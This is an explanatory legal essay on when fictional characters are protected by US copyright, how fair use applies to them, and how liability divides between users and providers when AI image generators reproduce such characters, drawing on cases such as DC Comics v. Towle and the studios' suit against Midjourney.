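# Copyright in Fictional Characters and Who Is Liable When AI Tools Copy Them

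## The basic rules and the parties involved

A fictional character can have copyright protection separate from the film, book or game in which it appears. Someone who draws Darth Vader in a scene that is in no *Star Wars* film may therefore still infringe copyright. When an artist or a toy maker copied a character, it was usually clear who had done the copying. It is less clear with image and video generators, because a user writes the prompt and a company's computers produce the image or video. Each can argue that the other made the copy.

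In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, the company behind a popular image generator, in a US court. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes the suit as the first by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company. It was still pending in November 2026, when the Congressional Research Service last updated *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, which cites a count of more than 150 American copyright suits against AI companies. Most of those suits challenge the copying of works to train a model. Disney and Universal also object to the model's output, and they want Midjourney held liable for it regardless of who typed the prompt.

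### What copyright covers

Copyright begins when an author fixes an original work in some lasting form, such as a drawing, a film or a computer file. A work is original if the author created it independently and with at least a little creativity. Registration is optional, though an owner generally needs it before suing.

Under Section 102 of the Copyright Act, copyright protects expression but not ideas, even when the ideas appear in an original work. The Ninth Circuit's *17.1 Preliminary Instruction*, a model that trial judges in California and other western states can read to jurors, calls the idea the "what" and its expression the "how". For example, anybody may write about a masked villain in black armor who serves an empire, because that is an idea, but the particular helmet, cape and breathing apparatus that the *Star Wars* films gave such a villain are expression.

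The line is harder to draw when an idea has a customary look. For *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, a study of how copyright applies to generative AI, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023) typed "ice princess" into Midjourney and got portraits in blue and white, with flowing hair and ice crystals. The portraits resemble Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, but much of the resemblance comes from stock ways of picturing wintry glamour. Copyright doesn't protect stock elements, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*. Lee and colleagues add that this holds even for details that became stock because of the *Frozen* films. A court has to set these elements aside before it compares two works. Tests specific to characters then determine how much of the character remains and whether that is enough to protect.

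What the owner gets is a set of exclusive rights. Section 106, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, reserves to the owner the right to do the following things or to authorize others to do them:

- reproduce the work in copies;
- prepare derivative works, meaning new works based on the existing one, such as a sequel, an adaptation or a new picture of a character;
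- distribute copies to the public;
- perform the work publicly;
- display the work publicly.

A sixth right covers digital transmission of sound recordings and matters little for characters. One generated picture can involve several of these rights. The studios' complaint against Midjourney alleges reproduction, public display and distribution of both direct copies and derivative works.

### Proving infringement

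An owner who sues must prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work. The Supreme Court set out these requirements in a 1991 case about telephone directories, and the Ninth Circuit's *17.5 Copyright Infringement* repeats them for jurors. The copying requirement has two parts. The defendant must have actually copied the work, so two people who independently draw the same creature do not infringe. The defendant must also have taken enough protected expression to count as infringement.

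Direct proof of copying, such as an admission, is rare. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying*, an owner can instead show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar, or that they are so strikingly similar that coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The defendant may respond with evidence of independent creation. Lee and colleagues note that the Bee Gees did this in *Selle v. Gibb* with a work tape of the sessions in which they composed "How Deep Is Your Love".

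The Congressional Research Service suggests that, for a generator, access might mean that the work was in the training data. An owner needs to find only one copy of the character in the dataset, while a company that denies copying has to rule out every copy and every picture based on one. For a famous character, that presumably includes a lot of fan art. A company whose model draws Mario on request will struggle to argue that it created the character independently.

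Infringement also requires substantial similarity, meaning a sufficient degree of likeness in protected expression. Courts have not defined it well. Some ask whether two works share a "total concept and feel", others whether an ordinary person would be unable to tell them apart. Courts also use the phrase for the likeness that helps to prove copying in the first place, which Lee and colleagues call "probative" similarity to avoid confusion. Trivial copying does not count. In one case Lee and colleagues cite, a film showed a pinball machine with copyrighted artwork in the background of a scene, and the court found no infringement because the machine played no part in the plot. A small Minion on a poster at the back of a generated street scene might escape for the same reason, but one that fills the frame would not.

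An owner who proves all this may still lose if the defendant has a valid defense. The most important defense is fair use, which permits some unlicensed uses. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four statutory factors.

### Intent and damages

Lee and colleagues describe direct infringement as strict liability, meaning that the defendant must have intended to make the copy but need not have intended to infringe or known that the copy was an infringement. George Harrison lost a lawsuit over "My Sweet Lord" (1970) because a court found that he had subconsciously reused the melody of "He's So Fine" (1962). The rule still applies. In *Williams v. Gaye* (2018) (available on Docket Alarm, a court-records site), the Ninth Circuit approved a jury instruction that infringement does not require guilty knowledge. The rule matters for AI generators because a user may receive a protected character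 without recognizing it.

State of mind does affect the price. An owner can claim actual losses plus the infringer's profits, or can choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The amounts appear in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, the official text of that chapter of the Act:

| Infringer's state of mind | Statutory damages per work |
| --- | --- |
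| Ordinary case | $750 to $30,000 |
| Willful, if the owner proves it | up to $150,000 |
| Innocent, if the infringer proves it | as little as $200 |

To qualify for the innocent rate, the infringer must have been unaware of infringing and have had no reason to suspect it. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.38 Copyright*, a finding of innocence permits a reduction but does not require one. The Copyright Alliance, a group that represents rights holders, says the reduction is unavailable where the work carries a proper copyright notice, which studio films normally do.

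These sums apply per work, not per copy. A user who makes 500 pictures that copy from one film faces a single award. A company that willfully copies from 100 films faces a total of $75,000 to $15 million. Works are harder to count for characters, because some courts compare a defendant's drawing with the character as it appears across several of the owner's works, not with any single work. The range is also unusually wide, and the legal scholars Samuelson and Wheatland find little guidance in the statute on where in it an award should fall. They call the United States an outlier in the world for letting plaintiffs choose such awards.

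Two other features of the remedies affect whom an owner will choose to sue. If two parties are jointly liable for the same infringement, the owner can collect the whole award from either, so the richer one is the more likely target. Courts can also issue injunctions and order the destruction of infringing copies and of the plates, molds, film negatives "or other articles" that could reproduce them. An owner could argue that a trained model is one of these "other articles", and an order to destroy it would threaten an AI company far more than a $150,000 award.

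### Direct and secondary liability

A defendant can be liable for its own infringement or for somebody else's. Direct infringement means doing the copying, adapting, distributing, performing or displaying oneself. Where a machine is involved, courts also require volitional conduct, meaning that the defendant's own act, and not merely its automated system, caused the copy. Secondary liability is liability for somebody else's infringement. It is contributory when the defendant intentionally caused the infringement, a test that the Supreme Court narrowed in March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. It is vicarious when the defendant could control the infringement and profited directly from it. Both kinds require a direct infringer,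 so a company cannot be secondarily liable for what a user did if the user did nothing unlawful. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *17.20 Secondary Liability*, jurors consider the vicarious claim only if they find that another person infringed.

Trademark law is separate from copyright law. It protects names, logos and other signs that buyers use to identify a product's source, and courts usually decide infringement by asking whether buyers are likely to be confused. A character's name or image can be a trademark as well as part of a copyrighted work, and trademark rights can continue after the copyright expires.

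### The parties

Lee and colleagues describe generative AI as a supply chain that runs from human works to the generated picture, where a choice at one stage changes the legal risk at the next. Five parties along that chain matter for character copyright.

The first party is the character's owner, which is often a studio or game company rather than the artist who drew the character, because authors can transfer their rights in writing. Anyone who holds one of the exclusive rights, including a company with an exclusive license, can sue for infringement of that right.

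The model developer gathers the training data and trains the model on it. A second company may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. Even then, the model is what Lee and colleagues call "an inert artifact" that only experts with a lot of computing power can use.

A provider is a company that runs a generative tool and offers it to users, whether or not it trained the model. Midjourney trains and runs its own model, but a design app that rents another firm's model is also a provider. Providers decide which filters to use. A filter is any measure that keeps protected characters from appearing, whether it works on the request, inside the model or on the finished picture.

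The user is the person or business that enters a prompt (the text or image that describes what the tool should produce) and receives the output. Most users don't see the earlier stages and can't check what the model was trained on.

The last party is the later publisher, who puts the output on a T-shirt, in an advertisement or on a website. This is often the user, but someone else who publishes the output can infringe without ever having used a generator. LawShelf's *Exclusive Rights Granted Under Title 17 Section 106* gives a pre-AI example in which Jimmy buys 100 DVDs from a wholesaler he wrongly believes to be legitimate and sells them on a street corner. Although Jimmy copied nothing, he distributed copies, and distribution is a separate exclusive right. A shop is in much the same position if it buys a mascot design from a freelancer without knowing that a generator produced it and that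 it closely matches a protected character.

### Three example requests

How responsibility divides among these parties depends heavily on what the user asked for. Three requests mark out most of the ground.

In the first, the user asks for Darth Vader by name. The law firm Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* quotes a prompt of this kind from the studios' complaint, "Darth Vader walking around the Death Star with a red lightsaber", which returned a high-resolution, downloadable image within seconds. The resemblance is clearly not an accident. The dispute is over whether copyright protects Vader apart from the films, whether this user's purpose makes the picture a fair use, and whether the picture was made by the user, who chose the character, or the provider, whose system supplied every visible detail. If the user alone made it, the remaining question is whether the provider is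 liable for what the user did.

The second user describes a generic figure and unintentionally gets a protected character. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) reports that "video game plumber" produces Nintendo's Mario in most of the models tested, an effect it calls indirect anchoring. When Lee and colleagues asked Midjourney for "an adventurous archaeologist with a whip and a fedora", they got Indiana Jones, a dark-haired, stubbled man in a brown jacket and white shirt with a pouch slung across his shoulder. The prompt contained neither the name nor any of those features. Some nameless prompts are less innocent, such as another in their collection that asks for a figure in a red hat and blue overalls "similar to a well-known plumber". In the archaeologist case, a court would first have to separate protected expression from the stock character. It would then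 have to consider the user's position, since ignorance is no defense to direct infringement but the user's words contained nothing of the protected character. If the court decides that the user did not cause the copy, then either the provider is the direct infringer or there is none, and without a direct infringer there can be no secondary liability. Such prompts also cast doubt on filters that only block names.

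In the third scenario, the user uploads a picture of a protected character and asks for a new pose. The character now comes from the user, and the training data may not have included it. Lee and colleagues point out that a provider with detailed logs could show this, so the training data may not matter in proving copying. The user has probably made one copy just by uploading the picture, and the new pose may be a derivative work. Here the provider looks most like the owner of a photocopier, except that a photocopier reproduces the same page and this tool produces a new drawing. This scenario leaves open whether that difference makes the provider a copyist, and whether a safe harbor (a statutory limit on the liability of online services that meet set conditions) can cover a picture that the service itself generated from a user's upload.

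## When a fictional character is protected

The Copyright Act's list of the kinds of work it covers includes books, films and pictures, but not characters. Judges extended protection to characters case by case, starting from the distinction between ideas and expression. The federal appeals courts have not settled on one test. The Ninth Circuit's test is arguably the strictest, and it matters most to AI companies because Hollywood and Silicon Valley are both in that circuit.

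### Separating a character from its story

The case law starts with a dispute over a hit play, *Abie's Irish Rose*, in which a Jewish man secretly marries an Irish Catholic woman and their furious fathers make peace over the grandchildren. Universal later released *The Cohens and the Kellys*, a film that also had a Jewish-Irish marriage, quarreling fathers and a reconciliation. The playwright sued and lost. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, Judge Learned Hand (1930) imagined describing a play again and again, each time leaving out more of what happens, until only the theme or the title remains. At some point the description stops capturing the author's expression and captures only an idea, though Hand thought nobody would ever be able to say exactly where.

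Hand treated characters the same way. If *Twelfth Night* were in copyright, a writer who closely imitated Malvolio might infringe, but any writer could use a vain steward who falls in love with his mistress. He concluded that "the less developed the characters, the less they can be copyrighted". The young couple in *Abie's Irish Rose* were so undeveloped that Hand could say only that they were loving and fertile, and anybody may put loving and fertile lovers in a play. The Malvolio example was hypothetical because Hand knew of no case in which somebody had copied a character independently of the plot.

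The Ninth Circuit took a much stricter view in 1954, although its ruling favored an author. Dashiell Hammett and his publisher had sold Warner Bros. the film, radio and television rights to *The Maltese Falcon* for $8,500. Hammett kept using its characters in new stories and licensed its detective, Sam Spade, for a radio series that ran from 1946 to 1950. Warner Bros. argued that it had bought Spade too. Judge Stephens (1954), in *Warner Bros. Pictures, Inc. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.*, rejected this argument first as a matter of contract. The agreement mentioned the title but not the characters, and detective writers since Poe had carried their heroes from one story to the next.

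Stephens then turned to copyright itself, writing that a character might be protected if he "really constitutes the story being told", but not if he is only "the chessman in the game of telling the story". The court put Spade in the second category. If Spade fails this test in *The Maltese Falcon*, few other fictional detectives seem likely to pass it.

### The three-part test

Drawn characters gave the Ninth Circuit a way around its own decision. In 1978 it ruled for Disney against the makers of underground comics that showed Mickey Mouse and his friends in a promiscuous, drug-taking counterculture. (Whether parody excuses such a use is a question of fair use.) The court reasoned that Spade was a character in prose, whereas a comic-book character also has a physical form and is therefore more likely to contain some unique expression. Later decisions added phrases of their own. Judge Sandra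 Ikuta (2015), in *DC Comics v. Towle*, assembled them into a test for characters in comics, television and film:

1. The character must generally have "physical as well as conceptual qualities".
2. It must be "sufficiently delineated" to be recognizable as the same character whenever it appears. Across different productions it must display consistent, identifiable traits and attributes, although its appearance may change.
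3. It must be "especially distinctive" and contain "some unique elements of expression". A stock character does not qualify.

The character in that case was the Batmobile. Mark Towle built replicas of the car from the 1966 television series and the 1989 film, and sold them for about $90,000 each. The Batmobile met the first part of the test because it had appeared both in drawings and as a real car on screen. For the second part, Ikuta compared the comics, the series and the film and found that the car kept the same main traits as its design changed. It was always a crime-fighting vehicle with the latest weapons and far more power and agility than an ordinary car, and it almost always looked like a bat. Towle pointed to a 1988 comic that showed it as an armored tank, but the court treated this as a costume change, no more important than James Bond's switch from swimming trunks to a tuxedo.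 The court also found the Batmobile distinctive because it had a famous name of its own and a role as Batman's loyal sidekick.

The ruling also protects a character when someone copies a licensed version of it. Other companies had made the television and film Batmobiles under license, and neither car directly copied one from the comics. DC could still sue because both cars drew on a character it had created, and copying a licensed version indirectly copies the original. The same reasoning would presumably apply to an image generator whose training data contained Batman film stills and toys but no comic books.

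### Characters that fail

The Moodsters are five color-coded characters, each representing one emotion. Denise Daniels, an expert on children's emotional development, pitched them to Disney and other companies from 2005 onward. In 2015 Disney released *Inside Out*, a film about five emotions who live in a girl's head, and Daniels sued. Judge McKeown (2020), in *Daniels v. The Walt Disney Co*, upheld the pretrial dismissal of her claim. Nobody can own the idea of using a color or a character to represent an emotion, and the Moodsters themselves had changed too much to pass the second part of the test. They were thin and insect-like in the 2005 pitchbook and the 2007 pilot, but the toys sold in 2015 were cuddly bears in detective hats. The angry one was called Roary, then Rizzi, then Razzy. The court also found the characters too generic to pass the third part, and it rejected Daniels's argument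 that the five were protected as an ensemble.

Daniels could also try the "story being told" test from the Sam Spade case, which McKeown held is still a separate way to win protection. The test is hard to meet, and the Moodsters fell far short because they mainly served to introduce emotions.

The court counted the bears against Daniels because the test covers every version of a character. This is odd, since her team developed the bears after Disney had started work on *Inside Out*. An owner who redesigns a character too freely can apparently weaken the claim to the earlier design.

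The other notable failure is also a car, a Ford Mustang that thieves code-name "Eleanor" in *Gone in 60 Seconds* (1974), two follow-ups and a remake in 2000. Denice Halicki, the widow of the man who made the first three films, objected to Mustangs that Carroll Shelby Licensing had licensed another company to build. In 2008 a Ninth Circuit panel suggested that Eleanor might qualify as a character, and the Ninth Circuit later relied on that passage when it held that the Batmobile was protected. In 2025 a different panel held that Eleanor failed every part of the test.

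Judge Kernodle's opinion in *Carroll Shelby Licensing, Inc. v. Halicki* (2025) made the most difference to the first part of the test. Until then, any character with a visible form had more or less passed it automatically. Kernodle wrote that "conceptual qualities" matter just as much, such as acting with agency, showing emotion or personality, speaking, thinking and interacting with other characters. A character need not have all of these. The Batmobile had enough personality because the comics describe it as waiting like an impatient steed. Eleanor, the car in this case, only goes where its driver takes it, which makes it "more akin to a prop than a character".

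On consistency, the panel counted eleven cars named Eleanor across the four films, including a yellow one, a gray one and a rusty one with no paint. Halicki said the car always suffered severe damage, but fewer than half of the eleven were damaged at all. Eleanor also had no traits that set it apart from other sports cars in action films.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Halicki's lawyers, Coates, Wax and colleagues (2025), asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. They described a scene in the remake in which the thief knocks off Eleanor's mirror, the engine dies, and the car restarts only after he pleads with it. The opinion does not discuss this scene, so the criticism is fair. They also warned that the ruling would leave the Death Star and the Millennium Falcon without protection. That goes too far, because a spaceship that is not a character can still be an original design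 within a film, and copying it may infringe the film's copyright. The trial judge in the Batmobile case also held, as an alternative ground, that the car was protected as a sculpture, though the Ninth Circuit did not need to decide that point.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Halicki's case on November 10, 2025, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *High Court Won’t Consider If Car Named ‘Eleanor’ Is A Copyrightable Character* (2025). The test therefore remains in force in California, though the Court did not endorse it. The question of when a character is protected has since come up there in the studios' suit against MiniMax, a Chinese AI company.

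Even when a character fails the test, the works it appears in remain copyrighted. The Moodsters pitchbook and pilot are still protected, for example, so anyone who copied a frame of the pilot could infringe. But the owner loses any claim against people who copy the character without copying a particular picture of it. That loss matters more with image generators, which can put a character in a scene that no artist has drawn.

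### Drawn and written characters

Other appeals courts require less. According to a petition by Coates and colleagues, the Second, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits protect a character to the extent that it is distinct from a stock character. The petition is advocacy, and its argument is stronger if the courts look divided, but the difference is real. The Seventh Circuit's leading case is *Gaiman v. McFarlane* (2004).

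Neil Gaiman wrote an issue of the comic *Spawn*, which Todd McFarlane drew and published. Gaiman introduced several characters, including an old drunk named Cogliostro. McFarlane later argued that Gaiman had contributed only an unprotected stock figure. Judge Richard Posner agreed that nobody could copyright a character described merely as "an unexpectedly knowledgeable old wino". But the finished Cogliostro had a name, a face and dialogue, and the combination was distinctive enough to protect. Gaiman and McFarlane owned the copyright together, even though neither's contribution might have been enough alone.

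Posner used Sam Spade to explain why pictures matter so much. Hammett describes Spade's face in some detail at the start of the novel, but readers still hardly know what he looks like, whereas everybody knows the face of Humphrey Bogart, who played him in the film. Posner also wrote that the Ninth Circuit's 1954 decision was wrong.

A character in prose can still qualify for protection, but through names, habits and history more than looks. Loeb & Loeb's *Daniels v. Walt Disney Company* (2018) reports that the trial judge in the Moodsters case listed Tarzan and Sherlock Holmes, who both began in prose, with Batman and Superman as sufficiently delineated characters.

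Suppose a novel describes its heroine only as tall and dark-haired, and a user asks an image generator to draw her. The picture may contain very little of the novelist's expression, because the generator has to supply a face, clothes and a posture that the novelist never described. If a film version exists and the picture shows the film's costume and styling, the film's owner has a much better claim than the novelist would have had alone.

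### How protection runs out

In the United States, copyright in most older works that are still protected lasts until the end of the 95th calendar year after publication. The films and books featuring a long-running character therefore enter the public domain one after another, and the character enters it in stages.

The leading case is about Sherlock Holmes. Leslie Klinger co-edited an anthology of new Holmes stories, and his publisher paid Arthur Conan Doyle's estate $5,000 for a license. When he planned a sequel, the estate threatened to block its distribution (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd*, 2014), and Klinger went to court. Posner (2014), in *Leslie Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd*, counted 56 Holmes stories and four novels. Ten of the stories, published between 1923 and 1927, were still under copyright, and the other works were in the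 public domain.

The estate argued that those ten stories were enough to keep the whole character under copyright. It distinguished "flat" characters, who never develop, from "round" ones such as Holmes and Watson, whom Doyle had not finished creating until his last story. The court disagreed. Loeb & Loeb's *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd* (2014) summarizes the rule: when a story enters the public domain, its characters do too, and copyright in a later story protects only the original material it adds. In 2014 a writer could freely use Holmes, Watson and their rooms in Baker Street, but had to avoid details that first appeared in the last ten stories, such as Watson's second marriage.

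Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd* (2014) notes that the Second Circuit had earlier reached the same result for characters in a series of scripts when only the early scripts were in the public domain. It also reports the estate's best policy argument, that an author may need many years to perfect a character and would be discouraged if the early versions were already in the public domain. This is a weak argument for a 95-year term. Few authors plan that far ahead, and accepting the argument would have let an owner keep the rights to a character indefinitely by publishing a new installment every few years.

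The same rule applies to Mickey Mouse. *Steamboat Willie* (1928) entered the public domain in January 2024, along with its version of Mickey, who is black and white and has bare hands. His white gloves first appeared in 1929 and entered the public domain in January 2025. Features that Disney first gave him in later films stay protected until the copyrights in those films expire.

Whether modern animation counts as an addition is unsettled. Pifer-Foote, in *Analyzing Tech Regulation*, asks whether somebody who animated the *Steamboat Willie* character digitally would infringe Disney's copyright in its computer-animated Mickey. Using the technique alone probably would not infringe, because copyright does not cover methods, but copying the particular face and proportions of Disney's digital model could.

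Works from 1930 entered the public domain in the United States in January 2026. They include the first appearances of Betty Boop, Nancy Drew, Blondie and the dog later named Pluto, as well as the first Miss Marple novel. Only the 1930 versions are in the public domain. Betty Boop, for instance, first appeared with a dog's floppy ears, and her more familiar human form came later. The book edition of *The Maltese Falcon* also dates from 1930, so anyone in the United States may now write a new Sam Spade story based on it, and the dispute between Hammett and Warner Bros. could not arise today. Trademark rights may still limit some uses.

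### Three figures put to the test

**Darth Vader** should pass easily. He has a body, a helmet and a cape, and he speaks, gives orders and kills people, which satisfies the first part of the test even under the interpretation in the Eleanor ruling. For the second part, his mask, mechanical breathing, red lightsaber and menace persist from film to film, whoever is inside the suit. He does lose the mask at one point, but under the reasoning of the Batmobile case, that shouldn't matter any more than James Bond wearing swimming trunks. For the third part, many villains wear black and some wear masks, but the full combination of traits is distinctive to Vader.

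A picture of Vader in a new setting would copy protected expression, but a picture of a generic warlord in black armor would not. Many AI outputs will fall between the two, and courts have no formula for deciding those cases.

Suppose a human illustrator draws an old man with a white beard, a pointed hat, a robe and a staff, and an AI generator later produces another old man with the same four features. The illustrator's wizard is not a protected character. With only one picture, he can hardly show that its traits persist across appearances. Even with more pictures, the wizard would fail the third part of the test because it is a stock figure, much like the magician in an earlier Ninth Circuit case who wore a tuxedo and a cape with a red lining.

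The drawing itself has copyright as a picture, and a close copy of its lines and composition could infringe. If the illustrator gives the wizard a name, an unusual face and a settled personality, and keeps them through several books, the wizard may also become protectable as a character, as Cogliostro did. The owner would still have no claim to the beard and the hat.

**Mickey Mouse as a wizard.** In *Fantasia* (1940) Mickey wears a red robe and a blue pointed hat decorated with stars and a moon. That film stays in copyright through 2035. Mickey as a whole passes the test, but that does not settle how much of him Disney still owns. To find out, one has to take the features one at a time and ask where each first appeared:

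- The round ears, the snout and the short trousers are in the 1928 film, so they are free.
- The gloves date from 1929, so they are free too.
- A robe and a pointed hat are stock clothing for a wizard, and anybody may use them.
- The specific design of the robe and hat, and the way *Fantasia* redrew Mickey himself, are still protected as far as they are original.

An artist can draw the 1928 Mickey Mouse in a green robe and a hat of the artist's own design. A user who types "Mickey Mouse as a wizard" into an AI tool has less control over the output, which may combine the public-domain mouse with a protected hat. The user would need to know the character's history to notice.

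The two rulings are in tension. Kernodle refused to consider the Eleanor of the remake alone and said that courts look at every work in which a character appears. The Holmes ruling separates the works by date. A court could reconcile them by using all the versions to decide whether there is a protectable character, then sorting its features by date to decide which are still protected. Neither opinion includes this approach, and they come from different circuits.

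### The objection to owning characters

Some scholars think these tests run into trouble because characters are poorly suited to ownership. Zahr Said's *Fixing Copyright in Characters* (2013) approaches the problem through literary theory. In the Eleanor case, a group of law professors filed a brief that, according to Coates and colleagues, ultimately argued that copyright should not protect characters at all. No federal appeals court has adopted that position.

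A judge can compare a film or a drawing directly with the alleged copy, but readers and viewers put a character together from many works, partly out of their own imagination. In a lawsuit, the owner's lawyer usually does this after seeing what the defendant made, and can choose the traits to match. The courts' list for James Bond includes his martinis, but also less specific traits such as cold-bloodedness, marksmanship, physical strength and sophistication, which would fit many fictional spies. Hand had faced the same problem in 1930, when the playwright submitted a chart that matched the characters in the two works by emotions such as love, anger and disgust. He found the words too general to be useful and thought a judge should rely on a spectator's overall impression of each character, but the second part of the Ninth Circuit's test brings back something rather like the chart.

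Eleanor's history supports the objection, because the same court used almost the same words in 2008 and 2025 but reached opposite results. Fame also seems to affect the results, although it has nothing to do with originality. Coates and colleagues note that when the Ninth Circuit denied the magician protection, it mentioned that his video had sold only about 17,000 copies.

The stronger reply is that audiences recognize characters quite reliably. A child can pick out Mickey in a style Disney never used, so there is evidently something to copy, even if lawyers describe it badly. Many other lines in copyright are also hard to place. Hand admitted that his own would seem arbitrary wherever he drew it, but thought he still had to draw it. The usual reply is that characters are often worth more than the stories they come from, and that authors will put less work into them if anyone can take them.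 Halicki sells Eleanor replicas for more than $500,000, and the rival car had all but two of the twelve features that her side says make Eleanor unique. The price is evidence of the car's value but doesn't show that the car is a character, since people will also pay a lot for a car they have seen in a film.

A new picture of Darth Vader shares most of his design with thousands of existing film frames, and the owner could sue over those frames, or over the right to make derivative works, without claiming a separate copyright in the character. This makes it less likely that an imitator could escape liability by drawing a new pose, as defenders of separate protection can argue. The objection is strongest for characters in prose, for props and for figures their authors barely sketched. The owners of the famous film characters in the suits against AI companies would probably have a good claim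 with or without separate protection.

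## When using a protected character is fair

Most pictures that people request from an image generator do not match any existing frame or drawing, but this rarely protects the user, because an owner's rights extend to new works based on old ones. Fair use is usually the user's better argument. It depends mainly on why the user included the character and whether the result competes with anything the owner sells or licenses.

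### The right to make derivative works

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994) quotes the statutory definition of a derivative work, which includes translations, film versions and art reproductions. American authors did not always have a right over such works. In *SunTrust Bank v. Houghton Mifflin Company*, Judge Birch (2001) cites an 1853 ruling that a German translation of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* did not infringe because it was not literally a copy of the book. In 1909, Congress gave authors control over imitations.

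A user might ask an AI tool for a picture of Darth Vader repairing a bicycle on a beach. No *Star Wars* film has such a scene, but the copyright owner doesn't need a matching frame to prove infringement. A court would set aside the beach and the bicycle and compare the figure with Vader as he appears in the films. If the figure has Vader's design, the picture probably infringes both the right to reproduce that design and the right to adapt it.

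Courts have long applied this reasoning to human artists. *Walt Disney Productions v. Air Pirates* concerned underground comics that put Mickey Mouse in a drug-taking counterculture. Although the plots were very different from Disney's, Judge Wollenberg (1972) granted Disney a preliminary injunction. When the court ruled for Disney three years later, it treated the new plots and the characters' altered personalities as immaterial and asked only whether the figures were substantial copies.

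The statutory definition of a derivative work covers any form in which somebody has "transformed" a work, yet courts are most willing to find fair use when they call a use "transformative". If every change counted as transformative, the defense would leave copyright owners with no exclusive right to make derivative works. In much of the case law since 1994, courts have tried to distinguish changes that support fair use from those that only produce a derivative work.

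### The four factors and the purpose of the use

American judges had applied fair use for more than a century before Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act in 1976. Even then the drafters conceded, in notes reprinted with *17 U.S.C. § 107 (Fair Use)*, that "no real definition of the concept has ever emerged". The statute gives criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of fair purposes, and tells courts to consider four factors:

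1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. the amount and importance of what the defendant took, compared with the work as a whole;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work or on its value.

Courts weigh the factors together, and the defendant has the burden of proof.

The leading case on the first factor arose from a crude version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" that the rap group 2 Live Crew wrote in 1989. The group offered to pay for permission, but the publisher refused. The group released the song anyway, and nearly a quarter of a million copies sold before the publisher sued. An appeals court held that a commercial use was presumptively unfair. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Souter wrote that the main question is whether the new work merely replaces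 the original or adds "something new, with a further purpose or different character". The more it adds, the less its commercial nature matters.

Souter also distinguished parody from satire. A parody has to borrow from a work to comment on it, while satire mocks something else, such as society in general, and needs a separate justification for borrowing. A writer who borrows only for attention, or "to avoid the drudgery in working up something fresh", has a much weaker defense. Whether the joke is in good taste doesn't matter. Parody isn't automatically fair, though, and the Court sent the case back because neither side had offered evidence about the market for a non-parody rap version.

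Two later cases about books show how much fair use depends on whether the new work criticizes the original. Alice Randall's novel *The Wind Done Gone* retells *Gone With the Wind* as the diary of Cynara, a former slave. The trial court counted fifteen borrowed characters, several thinly renamed, including Scarlett O'Hara as "Other". Randall's publisher argued that the novel was not substantially similar because it inverted the original. Judge Birch rejected this, writing that Randall had used "the very same copyrighted characters, settings, and plot". But he thought she would probably succeed with fair use, because she was attacking the original's romantic picture of slavery and could hardly do so without its characters. The appeals court lifted an injunction against publication. In a concurrence, Judge Marcus warned that the publisher's case would have been much tougher if Randall had merely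 retold the story from another character's point of view without criticizing it.

*Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!* put Captain Kirk and his *Star Trek* crew into scenes closely copied from Dr. Seuss books. Its makers raised almost $30,000 from the public before Seuss's company intervened. They thought parody would protect them, but Judge McKeown (2020), in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises, L.P. v. Comicmix LLC*, found that the book evoked Dr. Seuss without ridiculing him. The makers admitted that they could have used a different children's book, which suggested that they had no particular need for Dr. Seuss's work. During the lawsuit they argued that they had been criticizing the original's "banal narcissism", but McKeown dismissed this as an afterthought.

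This mash-up resembles an ordinary image request more than the other older cases do, since such requests often put a famous character somewhere unexpected because the combination is funny. The ruling also suggests that prompts could be used as evidence, because they record what the user wanted at the time. A user who later claims to have been criticizing Disney may have to explain why the prompt asked only for "Elsa on a skateboard, cute, 4K".

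### How much of the character the user took

The second fair use factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, seldom decides a case about characters. It favors the owner because fiction gets stronger protection than factual writing. But courts give it little weight in parody cases, since parodists almost always copy well-known creative works.

The third factor was decisive for the underground comics. Their creators, who called themselves the Air Pirates, had copied more than 17 Disney characters and printed at least 15,000 copies of each issue. Judge Cummings (1978), in *Walt Disney Productions v. the Air Pirates*, allowed a parodist to take what was necessary to "conjure up" the original, but gave three reasons why the Air Pirates had taken more. Readers already knew Mickey so well that a hint would have been enough. A recognizable caricature is also easy to draw in a comic. And the parody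 was about the characters' innocence, not their looks, so it did not require exact copies of their bodies and faces. The artists argued that the joke works best when the page at first looks like real Disney, but Cummings answered that the law doesn't entitle anybody to the "best parody".

Later courts have been more generous to parodists. In the Orbison case, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a parodist may take the "heart" of a work, because that is the part the audience recognizes. Birch added that a parodist may take more than the bare minimum, and he didn't treat Randall's borrowing of incidental details, such as the Tarleton twins' red hair, as defeating fair use. The older decision also treated excessive copying as enough to defeat fair use on its own, which is hard to reconcile with the later instruction to weigh all four factors together. The Air Pirates might do better today,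 but I doubt it, because Justice Kennedy cited their case with approval in 1994, when he denied protection to profiteers who "place the characters from a familiar work in novel or eccentric poses".

In *Messing with the Mouse*, Chua (2005) offers another explanation for the result, which is that courts tend to rule against parodists whose work is obscene or offensive, even though this should be irrelevant. The case lasted eight years and ended in a settlement that both sides called a victory.

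Making a caricature with an AI generator takes some deliberate effort. A human cartoonist can suggest Mickey with two circles and a nose, but a user who types Mickey's name into a generator will often get a complete and polished Mickey. If the user needed only a hint of the character, the extra copying counts against the user.

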